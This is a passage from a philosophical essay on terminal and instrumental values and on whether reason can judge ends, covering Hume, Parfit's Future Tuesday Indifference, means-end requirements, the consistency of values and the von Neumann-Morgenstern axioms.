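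Psychologists have also used these terms differently. In Milton Rokeach's 1973 value survey, "terminal" values are desirable states of life, such as freedom, and "instrumental" values are desirable ways of behaving, such as honesty. Honesty is therefore an instrumental value in the survey even for someone who values it for its own sake.

### Mixed motives, parts and means that become ends

People often want something both for itself and for its results. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon gives health, sight and knowledge as examples. He contrasts them with harmless pleasures, which people want only for their own sake, and with exercise and medical treatment, which he thinks people endure only for their results. Suppose someone values being healthy at 10 and a hiking trip at 5, and must be healthy to go on the trip. Health is then worth 15 to them. If a landslide closes the trail, health is still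 worth 10, whereas the car keys in the chocolate example became worth nothing.

A person can therefore still want something after losing one of the reasons for wanting it. In an exercise from the University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values*, John wants to visit Mary to borrow her car for the weekend, but he doesn't know that it is at the garage. Even if he knew, he would still want to visit, because he loves playing with her dog and values its company for its own sake. But the dog died last week, and John doesn't know that either. If he knew both facts, he would have no reason to go unless he also wanted to see Mary herself, even though his terminal values would be the same.

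Parts of an end are also easy to mistake for means. *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen 2022) gives the example of someone who values a cup of sugar for the sake of having a cake. The sugar becomes part of the cake, while the oven only helps to make it. A baker could make exactly the same cake in a different oven, but not without the sugar.

The distinction between terminal and instrumental values matters when people say they do something "for the sake of" a good life, such as seeing their friends. If friendship were only a means, they should be happy to replace their friends with anything that had the same effects. But they may mean that seeing friends is part of what a good life is for them, so nothing else would be quite the same. In Yudkowsky's model, friendship would then belong to the description of the outcome rather than to the steps that lead there.

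Means can also become ends. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money only for what it can buy, but some come to want it for its own sake, and can want to have it more than they want to spend it. He thought money had become part of happiness for these people.

It can be hard to tell whether an instrumental value has become terminal. Suppose the government announces that all banknotes will become worthless at midnight. A man who has hoarded cash because it makes him feel secure will rush out to spend it, while a man who has come to love the notes themselves may keep them. Hearing that they can't buy anything won't change his mind, because he no longer wants them for that. Other people save only out of habit. A retired woman may still skip small pleasures to save for a house she bought years ago. She hasn't acquired a new terminal value, and she will probably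 relax if someone points out that the house is paid for. The next section discusses whether there is anything wrong with a terminal value like the love of banknotes.

JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek see a similar change in human evolution. Friendship, love, curiosity and concern for health helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and people now want these things for their own sake. The comparison with Mill's case is loose, however, because the miser himself first wanted money as a means and later as an end, while our ancestors never made friends in order to spread their genes.

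### Imagining a thing without its consequences

The simplest way to look for a terminal value is to keep asking why something is good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone says helping people in need is good because it is good for their needs to be met. When asked why that is good, they say it brings people pleasure. When asked why pleasure is good, they may answer that it just is.

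Another way is to imagine the thing without its usual effects. Gloor tests the value of biodiversity by imagining a rare species of rodent that makes no difference to anything else. Someone who wouldn't mind if it disappeared probably values biodiversity only for what it does, such as keeping ecosystems stable, while someone who would mind may value it for its own sake.

The British philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a stricter test in 1903. He asked which things would be good if they existed "in absolute isolation". He used this test against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Hedonism implies that a world containing nothing but pleasure would be better than a world with slightly less pleasure that also had knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. Moore found this impossible to believe. A hedonist can reply that knowledge and love bring so much pleasure in ordinary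 life that we can't help thinking well of them, even when told to imagine that they add no pleasure.

That reply points to a weakness in every version of the test. People formed their reactions in a world where the thing has its usual effects, so someone who imagines finding a banknote that can't buy anything may still feel pleased. Yudkowsky thinks asking "Would you do X if Y?" can often reveal where a value comes from, but he warns that some imaginary dilemmas are misleading.

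Moore's version also removes too much. A pen alone in the universe couldn't have belonged to Lincoln, so the test rules out from the start valuing the pen for its history. In *Value Theory* (2014), Thomas Hurka contrasts the strict view behind this test with a looser one, on which a thing's intrinsic goodness is its own share of the goodness in the world, whatever that share depends on. Moore's test suits only the strict view. To find out whether something is a terminal value, one needs to remove only what it leads to, not its history or its connections. Some things can't exist in isolation anyway, such as a friendship, which requires friends.

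Even a perfect test of what each thing is worth alone wouldn't show what they are worth together. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates argues that pleasure is better when intelligence accompanies it. Suppose someone gives a utility of 2 to a life with pleasure but no understanding, 1 to a life with understanding but no pleasure, and 6 to a life with both. Adding the first two utilities would give 3, half the utility of the life with both. Yudkowsky's model avoids this mistake because it assigns utilities to whole outcomes.

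Other signs of a terminal value are no more reliable. People can have feelings about things they value only as means, as Tenen's discussion of feelings brings out. A driver whose newly repaired car breaks down may scowl at it and slam the hood, though they value the car only for getting around. Things that people value for their own sake can also be replaceable. Someone may value a pleasant sensation for its own sake and be just as happy with another exactly like it. And people can find a thing irreplaceable without valuing it for its own sake. In one of Tenen's cases, Candace loses a ring that her partner had received from a grandmother. Candace cares about the ring only because it gives her partner joy, but no other ring will do. Tenen concludes that the difference lies in people's reasons. Someone who values a thing for the sake of other things treats it as important because they want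 it to contribute to those other things.

### Is there a sharp line?

The American philosopher John Dewey, whose *Theory of Valuation* appeared in 1939, thought that people work out their ends and means together, rather than having ends first and then looking for means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She finds a log that would reach across, but it is narrow at one end and she has poor balance. Then she notices a hungry-looking bear on the other side, and by now she no longer wants to go to the lake. Dewey concludes that it is irrational to fix on an end before finding out what it will take to achieve it and what will follow from it.

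The advice is good, but the example doesn't show that means and ends are the same kind of thing. Suppose the woman values reaching the lake at 10, going home at 0 and a bad fall at −50, and has a 30% chance of falling if she crosses. If we ignore the bear, crossing has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8, so she should go home. She still values reaching the lake as much as before. She changes her plan because she also values not getting hurt, which she has always cared about.

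Dewey's point about goals is stronger when the goal is only an idea in someone's mind. Dewey (1964), in an essay reprinted after his death, calls such an idea an "end-in-view" and distinguishes it from the actual outcome. A builder's idea of a house helps direct the building, so the idea is itself a means, but the builder wants the house itself. As with the mother and her son, the thought that guides an action differs from what the thought is about.

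Another of Dewey's examples is harder to fit into Yudkowsky's model. A man shopping for a suit usually cares more about price and durability than style, but this time he gives style more weight because he needs the suit for job interviews. So far, style has only become more useful to him. But thinking about the suits may also teach him to appreciate style for its own sake, and he may expect his tastes to change again once he has a better-paid job. The model starts with a fixed utility function, so it doesn't determine which tastes he should use or how he should form new ones. Dewey is right that people often discover or change what they want while deciding what to do.

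But that doesn't abolish the distinction. Dewey himself accepted that deliberation always relies on something a person simply holds dear at the time, though they may question it later. A person can have an end now even if it later changes. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that nothing has intrinsic value, partly because we could never know that it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that something could have intrinsic value without anyone being able to know it. Beardsley's argument also matters less for terminal values, since a person can want something for its own sake without knowing whether it is good in itself.

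Critics on Less Wrong also suggest that people's values may form a network in which none is terminal. Someone may want to be healthy so that they can work, and want to work partly so that they can afford to stay healthy. What looks like a terminal value may just be the point where they stopped asking why. Loops like this are common, but someone who wanted health only for the sake of work and work only for the sake of health would have no reason to want either. Usually people also enjoy being well or take pride in their job. It is hard to say how much of the value comes from each source, and JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek say it is unknown whether people have terminal values clearly separate from their instrumental ones.

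Yudkowsky largely agrees. He doubts that the brain clearly marks the difference, since "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief. He also thinks that people can't list all their values or remember how they acquired them. He defends the simple model as a way to see the distinction before adding the complications of real minds. This idealization is reasonable because it helps people when a plan goes wrong. They can ask whether they would still want something if it no longer led to what they wanted it for, and they can often answer without knowing everything else they value.

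People also don't usually need to trace their values back to the things they want for their own sake. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek note that a value may be terminal only in relation to a particular plan. A student who studies just to get a job can treat the job as the end when choosing between two courses. But if the student would hate the only job on offer, they need to consider why they wanted a job.

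## Whether reason can judge our ends

On the two-part account, the man who keeps worthless banknotes because he loves them for their own sake isn't irrational. His beliefs about the notes are accurate, and keeping them achieves what he values.

His love of banknotes is still open to other criticism. It may be sad, or bad for his family, and he may be wrong about himself if what he really loves is feeling safe. The claim is only that someone who has the facts right makes no mistake in reasoning by wanting one thing for its own sake rather than another. Its best-known defender is the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume.

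### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reason and passion cannot struggle against each other. Earlier philosophers had often described such a struggle and said that reason ought to win it. By "passions" Hume means desires and aversions as well as emotions. He includes calm ones such as kindness to children, which people easily mistake for reason because they cause so little disturbance.

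He begins with what moves people to act. He thinks reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects. Mathematics affects action only by helping with causes and effects, as when a merchant adds up what he owes to learn what payment will settle the debt. And learning that one thing causes another moves people only if they care about one of the two. News that a berry cures headaches won't move someone who doesn't care about headaches, their own or anyone else's. So reason alone can't start an action. It can't stop one either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and reason supplies no impulses. This is why he says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

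Someone could accept all this and still think that reason can find fault with a desire, as a critic can find fault with a film without being able to stop it. Hume has a separate argument about criticism:

1. Something is contrary to reason only if it misrepresents the world, as a false belief does.
2. A passion doesn't represent the world at all, so it can't misrepresent it.
3. A passion can come with a false belief, either that something exists when it doesn't or that some means will achieve an end when it won't.
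4. So a passion is unreasonable only when it comes with a false belief of this sort, and even then the mistake is in the belief.

Fear of a burglar who isn't there rests on a false belief about what exists, and faith in a useless medicine is a false belief about what works. Correcting the belief is enough to end the fear or the faith. Similarly, Hume may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but he stops wanting it once someone convinces him that it doesn't. If a preference involves no false belief, there is nothing to correct, so Hume concludes that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger, or to accept his own ruin to spare a stranger a little unease.

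The second premise is hard to believe as Hume states it. He writes that his anger refers to other things no more than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. But people are angry at someone, and about something. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe a distinction between beliefs and intentions that preserves most of his point. A person who believes they went shopping, but finds the fridge empty and no receipt, should change the belief. A person who intends to go shopping on Wednesday, and notices that they haven't been yet, should go shopping. An intention is like an architect's blueprint, which is about a house but isn't wrong just because nobody has built the house. Desires resemble intentions in this way, so they can be about the world without being true or false.

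The first premise is more doubtful, because it makes falsehood the only fault that reason can find. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) objects that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. Even a belief can be unreasonable without being false, as when someone with no evidence guesses correctly. A desire might likewise be unreasonable because nothing about its object is worth wanting. Hume's argument doesn't rule this out, because he assumes that reason deals only with truth.

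The argument also has a consequence that many of Hume's admirers don't want. Suppose a man wants to be healthy more than anything else, knows that smoking is ruining his health, and lights a cigarette out of habit. He has no false beliefs, so by Hume's test he does nothing contrary to reason. Hume accepts this sort of result, since he says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is the lesser good. On the two-part account the smoker is irrational, because his way of choosing doesn't achieve what he values. The account therefore shares Hume's view of ends but needs its own grounds for criticizing people who choose bad means. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan mentions a related doubt about whether Hume held the view often attributed to him, that practical rationality is only a matter of fitting means to ends.

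### Requiring the means without endorsing the end

It may seem odd to criticize people for neglecting the means to a terrible end, as in Stephen Darwall's cleaver case, discussed earlier. Jo plans to murder Jay but doesn't intend to use the cleaver that the plan requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwall was attacking roughly this argument: Jo is irrational, so Jo must be ignoring a reason to use the cleaver; that reason can only come from Jo's plan to kill Jay, so people's reasons depend on their ends. If the argument worked, anyone could create a strong reason for an atrocity by deciding to commit one. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping".

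Darwall replied that Jo is irrational because Jo's attitudes clash, not because Jo is ignoring a reason. The same can be true of beliefs. Suppose Ali believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself can't fly. His beliefs are inconsistent, but this doesn't give him good grounds to think he can fly. He would do better to reconsider whether he is Superman.

There are two ways to state what rationality requires of Jo:

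- **Narrow scope:** if you intend an end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, you are required to intend the means.
- **Wide scope:** you are required either to intend the means, or to give up the end, or to give up the belief that the means is necessary.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes this requires intending to kill a rival. On the narrow reading, rationality requires the ruler to intend murder, while on the wide reading, the ruler can satisfy the requirement by resigning instead.

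Both readings need the careful wording about belief, because the requirement applies only when a person thinks they must intend the means now. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth knows that it will hurt, but she needn't intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. She does need to intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student needn't yet intend to submit the final paperwork for the degree, because she can trust herself to do so when the time comes. The philosopher Joseph Raz has suggested that people may rarely violate the requirement.

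The main objection to the wide reading is that it treats all three ways of restoring coherence as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* calls this the symmetry objection. If the ruler decides, with no new evidence, that the rival is harmless, the clash disappears, but only through wishful thinking. Giving up the end also looks more like escaping the requirement than meeting it, much as selling a car isn't a way of obeying the speed limit.

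A good answer to the complaint about wishful thinking is that the ruler has become coherent but has stopped following the evidence, which is a failure of epistemic rationality. The wide requirement doesn't have to explain every fault by itself. The complaint about escaping is harder to answer, but less seems to depend on it, because a ruler who resigns no longer has clashing attitudes, whether or not resigning counts as "meeting" the requirement.

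A further problem arises if the ruler can't give up either the ambition or the belief, because intending murder is then the only way to become coherent. If people ought to be coherent, and ought to do whatever that takes, then the ruler ought to intend murder, which is the conclusion the wide reading was supposed to avoid. Michael Bratman replies that people have a reason to be coherent only because they have a reason to govern themselves, and that someone who can't revise an end no longer governs that part of their life. But a ruler who doesn't know that the ambition is fixed might still think carefully and choose the murder, which looks like self-government. It seems better to deny that people always ought to do what coherence requires.

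The two-part account is close to the wide reading for plans but not for terminal values. Suppose the ruler puts a value of 10 on staying in power and 50 on the rival's life. The murder would lose more value than it gains, so the rational choice is to drop the plan and resign. But if the ruler values the rival's life at only 2, the murder has a net gain of 8 and is the rational choice. The account takes terminal values as given, so changing them isn't a way to resolve the conflict. "Rational" here means only that the choice serves the ruler's values, and a person can call the murder rational in this sense while thinking there is every reason to stop it. Philosophers who use "rational" to mean "supported by good reasons" will find this verdict strange.

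### Agony on a Tuesday

Parfit is one of them, and he looked for an end that would seem irrational even to people who sympathize with Hume. He imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about those that will come on a Tuesday. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one it hurts, and that "Tuesday" is just a name in a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

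The man makes no mistake by Hume's test, but Parfit thinks he is plainly irrational, because agony's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. People can sometimes defend choosing the worse of two pains, perhaps as a penance or to toughen themselves, but this man has no such defense.

Parfit objects to preferences that treat equally bad pains differently because of an arbitrary line, not to desires that are merely odd. Some people love cold showers and others can't stand the squeak of chalk, and he thinks neither group needs a justification. He calls wanting there to be parsley on the moon, an example from Thomas Nagel, "an excellent whim". In a milder case of the preferences he criticizes, a man cares fully about the next 12 months and half as much about everything after that. He would rather have three weeks of pain in 13 months' time than two weeks of it in 11 months, because he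 counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Another man gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out. These are crude versions of common attitudes, since many people care more about the near future and about their own community. Parfit allows that it may be defensible to care less about a pain because it is further off, but finds it hard to see how one extra week could halve its importance.

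Sharon Street defended the man who ignores Tuesdays in a 2009 paper, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post written in reply, sets out her view. If the man's preferences change at midnight, as in Parfit's description, he is like two people in conflict, one who arranges the agony on Monday and another who tries to get out of it on Tuesday. Street thinks this complicates the case, because we may be objecting to what Monday's man does to Tuesday's. So she also considers a man called Indy, whose attitude stays the same all week. When he is in pain on a Tuesday, he feels detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. She argues that once we picture Indy in detail, he seems strange but not obviously irrational.

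The post replies that Indy is a different case because his Tuesday pains don't make him suffer in the ordinary way. To separate the day from the suffering, it imagines him choosing between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, produced by a machine that also convinces him it is Wednesday so that he won't feel detached. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man. This is a good reason to think that Indy seemed sane because he was calm. It doesn't prove that real indifference is irrational, though, because the post relies on intuition to judge the Tuesday choice irrational.

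Hume's followers can explain much of that intuition without judging anyone's ends. Nobody has met a person like this, and if a friend talked this way, we would suspect that they hadn't properly imagined what Tuesday would be like. Parfit's man also makes choices that he will later mind. Suppose the operation would cause 90 units of pain on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday. On Monday he gives Tuesday's pain no weight, so he chooses Tuesday. But he will mind the pain when Tuesday comes, and he will suffer 90 units instead of 10. The two-part account leaves open whether achieving one's values means the values one has now or those one has over a whole life. If it means the whole life, the man is irrational by the standard of his own values.

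In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel defends a similar approach against Parfit's later argument that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, and that theories that base reasons on desires can't explain why. Sobel agrees that everyone has this reason but thinks such theories can explain it. Parfit himself says that agony is bad because the person dislikes the sensation. Sobel thinks a desire-based theory should give the most weight to this kind of attitude, because people know exactly what a pain is like while they are feeling it. Parfit replies that these theories can count only what a person wants now, or would want now if better informed. Sobel thinks Parfit defines such theories too narrowly.

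Counting future attitudes doesn't deal with every version of the case. Parfit distinguishes disliking a sensation from wanting not to be in a state that one dislikes. So we can imagine a man who intensely dislikes his Tuesday pains but never wants to avoid being in that state, either beforehand or at the time. Such a man may not be possible. If he is, a follower of Hume has to say that he makes no mistake, which counts against Hume's view.

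The Tuesday case also comes up in an argument about artificial minds. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay, objects that if Parfit's man were fully rational, he would realize that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. But by "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and Parfit's man could be very good at these even if he is irrational in some other way. Bostrom takes no side on whether he is. The thesis is therefore compatible with both Hume's view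 and Parfit's.

### Whether means need a reason for the end

In a 1997 paper, Christine Korsgaard objects to the idea that practical rationality could consist only of fitting means to ends. The *Instrumental Rationality* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the core of this kind of argument. People often say that a reason for an end is also a reason for the means. But if that is the only true principle about reasons, there are no reasons at all, because the principle gives us a reason for the means only if we already have a reason for the end. Suppose a madman wants to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a button would do it. If there is no reason to start the war, the fact that the button would start it is no reason to press it. Korsgaard concludes that nobody can be required to take the means to an end unless they also have a reason for the end.

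Korsgaard's own view comes from Kant. Wallace and Kiesewetter explain that, for Kantians like her, the principles of practical reason bind people because anyone who acts is already committed to them. Sylvan notes that in her later work, the rule that people should take the means to their ends is one aspect of a requirement that applies to them whatever they want.

A defender of Hume can reply that desires supply the missing reasons. If the madman wants war more than anything else, he has a reason to press the button. This reply concedes part of Korsgaard's point, because "people have reason to do what they most want" is an extra principle that isn't about means. But the principle doesn't rank some desires above others, so it still doesn't let reason judge ends. Many people, however, will refuse to believe that the madman has any reason to press the button.

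A better reply is to avoid talking about reasons. A locksmith can say that a burglar is bad at picking locks without thinking there is any reason to burgle. Similarly, we can say that someone is bad at getting what they want, or that their attitudes conflict, without endorsing what they want. The two-part account uses "rational" in this sense, so Korsgaard's argument doesn't refute it. But this reply leaves open why anyone should care about being rational in this sense.

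Some philosophers think that question is harder to ask than it looks. They adapt a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that the conclusion follows, and the tortoise accepts that too but still won't draw the conclusion. Similarly, suppose a person never takes the means to any of their ends. Giving them the further end of being instrumentally rational wouldn't help, because they wouldn't take the means to that end either. Peter Railton infers that instrumental rationality can't be just another end that a person might drop.

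This supports treating effectiveness differently from terminal values like friendship or banknotes, but it doesn't show that effectiveness is the only standard for action. According to the encyclopedia, a skeptic could regard instrumental rationality as an ability rather than an end, and still ask why they should use it.

### How people reason about what they want

Hume and Parfit disagree about whether a fully informed person can have an irrational end. People are rarely fully informed, and their ends are often vague or unsettled, so they have more use for reasoning about their ends than either side's examples suggest.

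Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), held that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for thinking through the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. A woman who was bitten by a dog as a child, for example, may know that most dogs are harmless but still want to avoid them. If going over the facts in this way would end her aversion, Brandt would call it irrational. This goes further than Hume's example of the fruit, in which the desire rested on a false belief, because the woman's beliefs are already correct.

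According to Sobel, one reason to trust informed desires is that they are for the thing as it really is. Someone who longs to live by the sea may want a place they have imagined, and spending three winters there would show them what they are choosing. But picturing the facts vividly can also change desires for the wrong reasons. A man who wants to give his sister a kidney might lose his nerve after picturing the surgery a hundred times, and that wouldn't show that his wish to help her was irrational. Parfit's man may also pass Brandt's test, since he already knows the facts and may go on ignoring Tuesdays however vividly he thinks about them. So the test can find desires that depend on ignorance or old associations, but it can't show that a desire is worth having.

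In his 1994 paper *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz argued that people can choose even final ends for good reasons. He called the goal of acquiring other goals a "maieutic" end, from the Greek word for midwifery. For example, a student wants a career she can devote herself to. She considers what medicine and law would each be like and chooses medicine. Ten years later, she wants to practice medicine well for its own sake. She acquired this new end through a sensible choice, unlike Mill's miser, who came to love money for itself without deciding to.

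A follower of Hume can correctly point out that the student's choice depended on something she already wanted, a career worth her devotion. But she still acquired a terminal value through good reasoning. The claim that "rationality does not choose terminal values" is therefore defensible only if it means that such reasoning has to start from something the person already cares about.

Ends can also be too vague to act on. In an example from Henry Richardson that Sylvan discusses, a diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the only such dish on the menu is a salad, and decides that it would be very nice. Eating the salad is what eating something light and vegetarian amounts to in that restaurant, not a means to it, and the diner now wants the salad for its own sake. Similarly, someone who intends to respect a housemate's privacy knocks on a closed door and waits for an answer because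 that is what respecting privacy amounts to in that situation.

The same sort of reasoning matters more for large ends such as being a good parent, and people can do it badly. A father might decide that being a good parent means paying the school fees, and hardly ever see his children. Richardson judges such a decision by how well it fits with the rest of what the person cares about. If the father also wants his children to trust him and hopes to know them as adults, he has good reason to reconsider. Hume could accept this, because the father would be correcting his decision in light of other things he wants. But a father who wanted nothing more from parenthood than to pay the fees would have no value of his own on which to base a correction. One could reply that his children's need for him gives him a reason anyway, though in *Reasons and Persons* Parfit left open whether rationality requires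 people to care about the needs of others.

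## What consistency among values requires, and why

Someone who agrees with Hume that no end is irrational on its own can still criticize how a person's ends fit together. On the two-part account, a person's values must be consistent, but this allows them to have several values and for the pursuit of one to sometimes hinder another.

Suppose Dana values both music and money. On a free afternoon, Dana can play music or work an extra shift, but not both. Dana will miss out on something either way, but that isn't a fault in Dana's values, just as there is nothing wrong with wanting both a coat and a pair of boots when there is only enough money for one.

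Now suppose Dana turns down a four-hour shift that pays $160 to play music. The next day, Dana gives up four hours of music to drive to a distant store and save $30 on groceries. Dana treated an hour of music as worth at least $40 on the first day and at most $7.50 on the second. Those rates are inconsistent, and Dana ended up with less money by acting on them. Working the shift and skipping the drive would have left Dana with the same four hours of music and $130 more.

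Whether Dana's choices are inconsistent depends on what else Dana cares about. They may be consistent if Dana was too tired to work on the first day, or enjoys long drives. An observer who knows only what someone chose can't be sure that the choices were inconsistent.

### From effectiveness to consistency

If rationality serves a person's values and doesn't pick them, it may seem to provide no grounds for criticizing a set of values. But there is an argument that it does:

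1. A way of choosing is instrumentally rational to the degree that it systematically achieves the person's values, whatever they are.
2. If a person trades their values at inconsistent rates, other choices would give them more of something they value and no less of anything else. If their preferences go round in a circle, they will prefer some other option to whatever they choose.
3. So no way of choosing that follows those rates or preferences can serve the person well.

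The argument doesn't determine which preferences a person should change. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Any of the six possible rankings of the three toppings would remove the circularity.

The argument also gives people a reason to care about consistency even if they don't value it for its own sake. Dana should care because Dana wants money and music. Someone who didn't mind losing any of the things inconsistency could make them lose would have no such reason, but it's hard to imagine such a person. Even someone indifferent to money would probably mind wasting their time.

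### A budget for saving lives

People can lose through inconsistency even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Suppose a health service cares only about how many lives it saves. It funds a program that saves one life for every $500,000, but not another that would save one for every $50,000. If it moved $500,000 from the expensive program to the cheaper one, that money would save ten lives instead of one. Each decision may have looked sensible to the committee that made it, but together they result in nine fewer lives saved.

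Yudkowsky has a similar example, based on an experiment published in 2000. Participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on the hospital's other needs. Most of them were angry with Robert for even considering the question. But the other needs may include saving lives too. Yudkowsky gives Robert $100 million to spend and a long list of options, including these:

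| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny's transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Teaching nurses better hygiene when they insert central lines | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |

If Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible, he should fund the options that cost least per life first and continue until the money runs out. He might end up funding everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and nothing that costs more. An observer could then describe him as putting a price of $500,000 on a life. If no single price fits his decisions, he could have saved more people with the same money.

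A dollar matters to Robert only because he could use it to save someone else. He doesn't need to have a price in mind, and several prices may fit his decisions. If nothing on his list costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, for example, his decisions fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. The rule is only approximate when some options are very large. A $200 million program that would save 100,000 people costs $2,000 per life, but Robert can't afford it.

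A health service might instead think that some lives matter more than others. It could consistently pay $500,000 to save a child and refuse to pay $50,000 to save an 80-year-old if it valued the child's life at least ten times as much. Many people would find those values abhorrent, but the service would still be consistent. It would be inconsistent if it used very different ratios in different hospitals.

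Yudkowsky shows what goes wrong when values are inconsistent with an example about fruit. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with, because she gave four apples for each orange and then traded oranges away for two or three. If a hospital followed the same pattern in choosing between saving children and saving old people, it would save fewer people in one group without saving any more in the other.

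### Four axioms

Real choices usually involve risk as well. Robert can't be sure how many patients the hygiene training will save. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for consistent preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Three holiday destinations, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, can illustrate these axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses them to show how lotteries can measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another.

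Completeness means that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to accept when the options are two investment funds, but harder when they are teaching two more people to read and helping two more people live to 60. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires people to have a view about every such pair.

Transitivity means that if a person likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, they like Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. Larry Temkin and others have questioned transitivity because people may compare different pairs in different ways. A buyer might compare one pair of cars by speed, another by safety and a third by beauty. John Broome replies that how desirable a car is, once fully described, can't depend on which other car it is compared with.

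Independence means that adding the same chance of the same thing to two options doesn't change which is better. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. A friend offers to toss a coin and give them a trip to Amsterdam if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they will get whichever of the other two trips they named beforehand. They should name Cardiff, because their choice matters only if the coin lands heads.

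Continuity means that if Cardiff is better than Bangkok and Bangkok is better than Amsterdam, some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. It follows that a person would accept a small enough chance of any outcome, however terrible, in exchange for a modest gain. As the encyclopedia points out, many people who say they would never risk death for $10 would probably cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, although a car might hit them.

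Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey all four axioms, there is a way to assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone whose preferences fit this pattern obeys the axioms.

The holiday example shows roughly why. Amsterdam, the worst trip, gets a utility of 0, and Cardiff, the best, gets a utility of 1. Continuity implies that some lottery between these two is exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets a utility of 0.75.

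Now take a lottery with a 50% chance of Bangkok and a 50% chance of Amsterdam. By independence, the person can replace Bangkok with the equally good lottery without making the whole any better or worse. That leaves an overall chance of Cardiff of

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375

with Amsterdam otherwise. This is also the expected utility of the original lottery. In the same way, a person can turn any lottery over the three cities into a simple chance of Cardiff, and the higher this chance, the better the lottery. So a lottery with a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam would be slightly better than the one above. (The proof assumes that people care only about the overall chance of each trip, not about how many draws it takes to settle it.)

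### What the theorem leaves open

The axioms don't restrict what people may want. A saint can obey them, and so can a miser or a man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. Schwarz writes that a utility function represents an agent's desires, and that we don't want to impose substantive constraints on it. Utilities only describe how a person ranks the things they already want, such as friendship or health, and the risks they would take for them. Utility isn't an extra good that people should pursue instead of those things.

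The theorem also doesn't show that people have these numbers in their heads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have objected that preferences that fit expected utility also fit other descriptions, in which the person has different degrees of belief and follows a different rule. So even if we can describe someone as maximizing expected utility, that doesn't show that they do.

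Consistency is also not enough to make a person effective. The smoker described earlier wants to be healthy more than anything else but lights a cigarette out of habit. If he always does this, his choices may be perfectly consistent, and an observer who saw only those choices could describe him as someone who values cigarettes more than health. The observer would need other evidence, such as what he says he wants, to find out that he is failing by his own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a puzzle for expected utility theory, which seems to require both consistent preferences and a preference for the means to one's ends. The smoker's case suggests that a person can have consistent preferences without preferring the means to his ends, at least if "preference" just means a pattern of choice.

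The theorem therefore supports the two-part account only if there is some reason to obey the axioms. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends them by arguing that people who break them can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. He thinks such arguments succeed for completeness, transitivity and independence, and that a very similar argument works for continuity. The best-known of these arguments is about preferences that go round in a circle.

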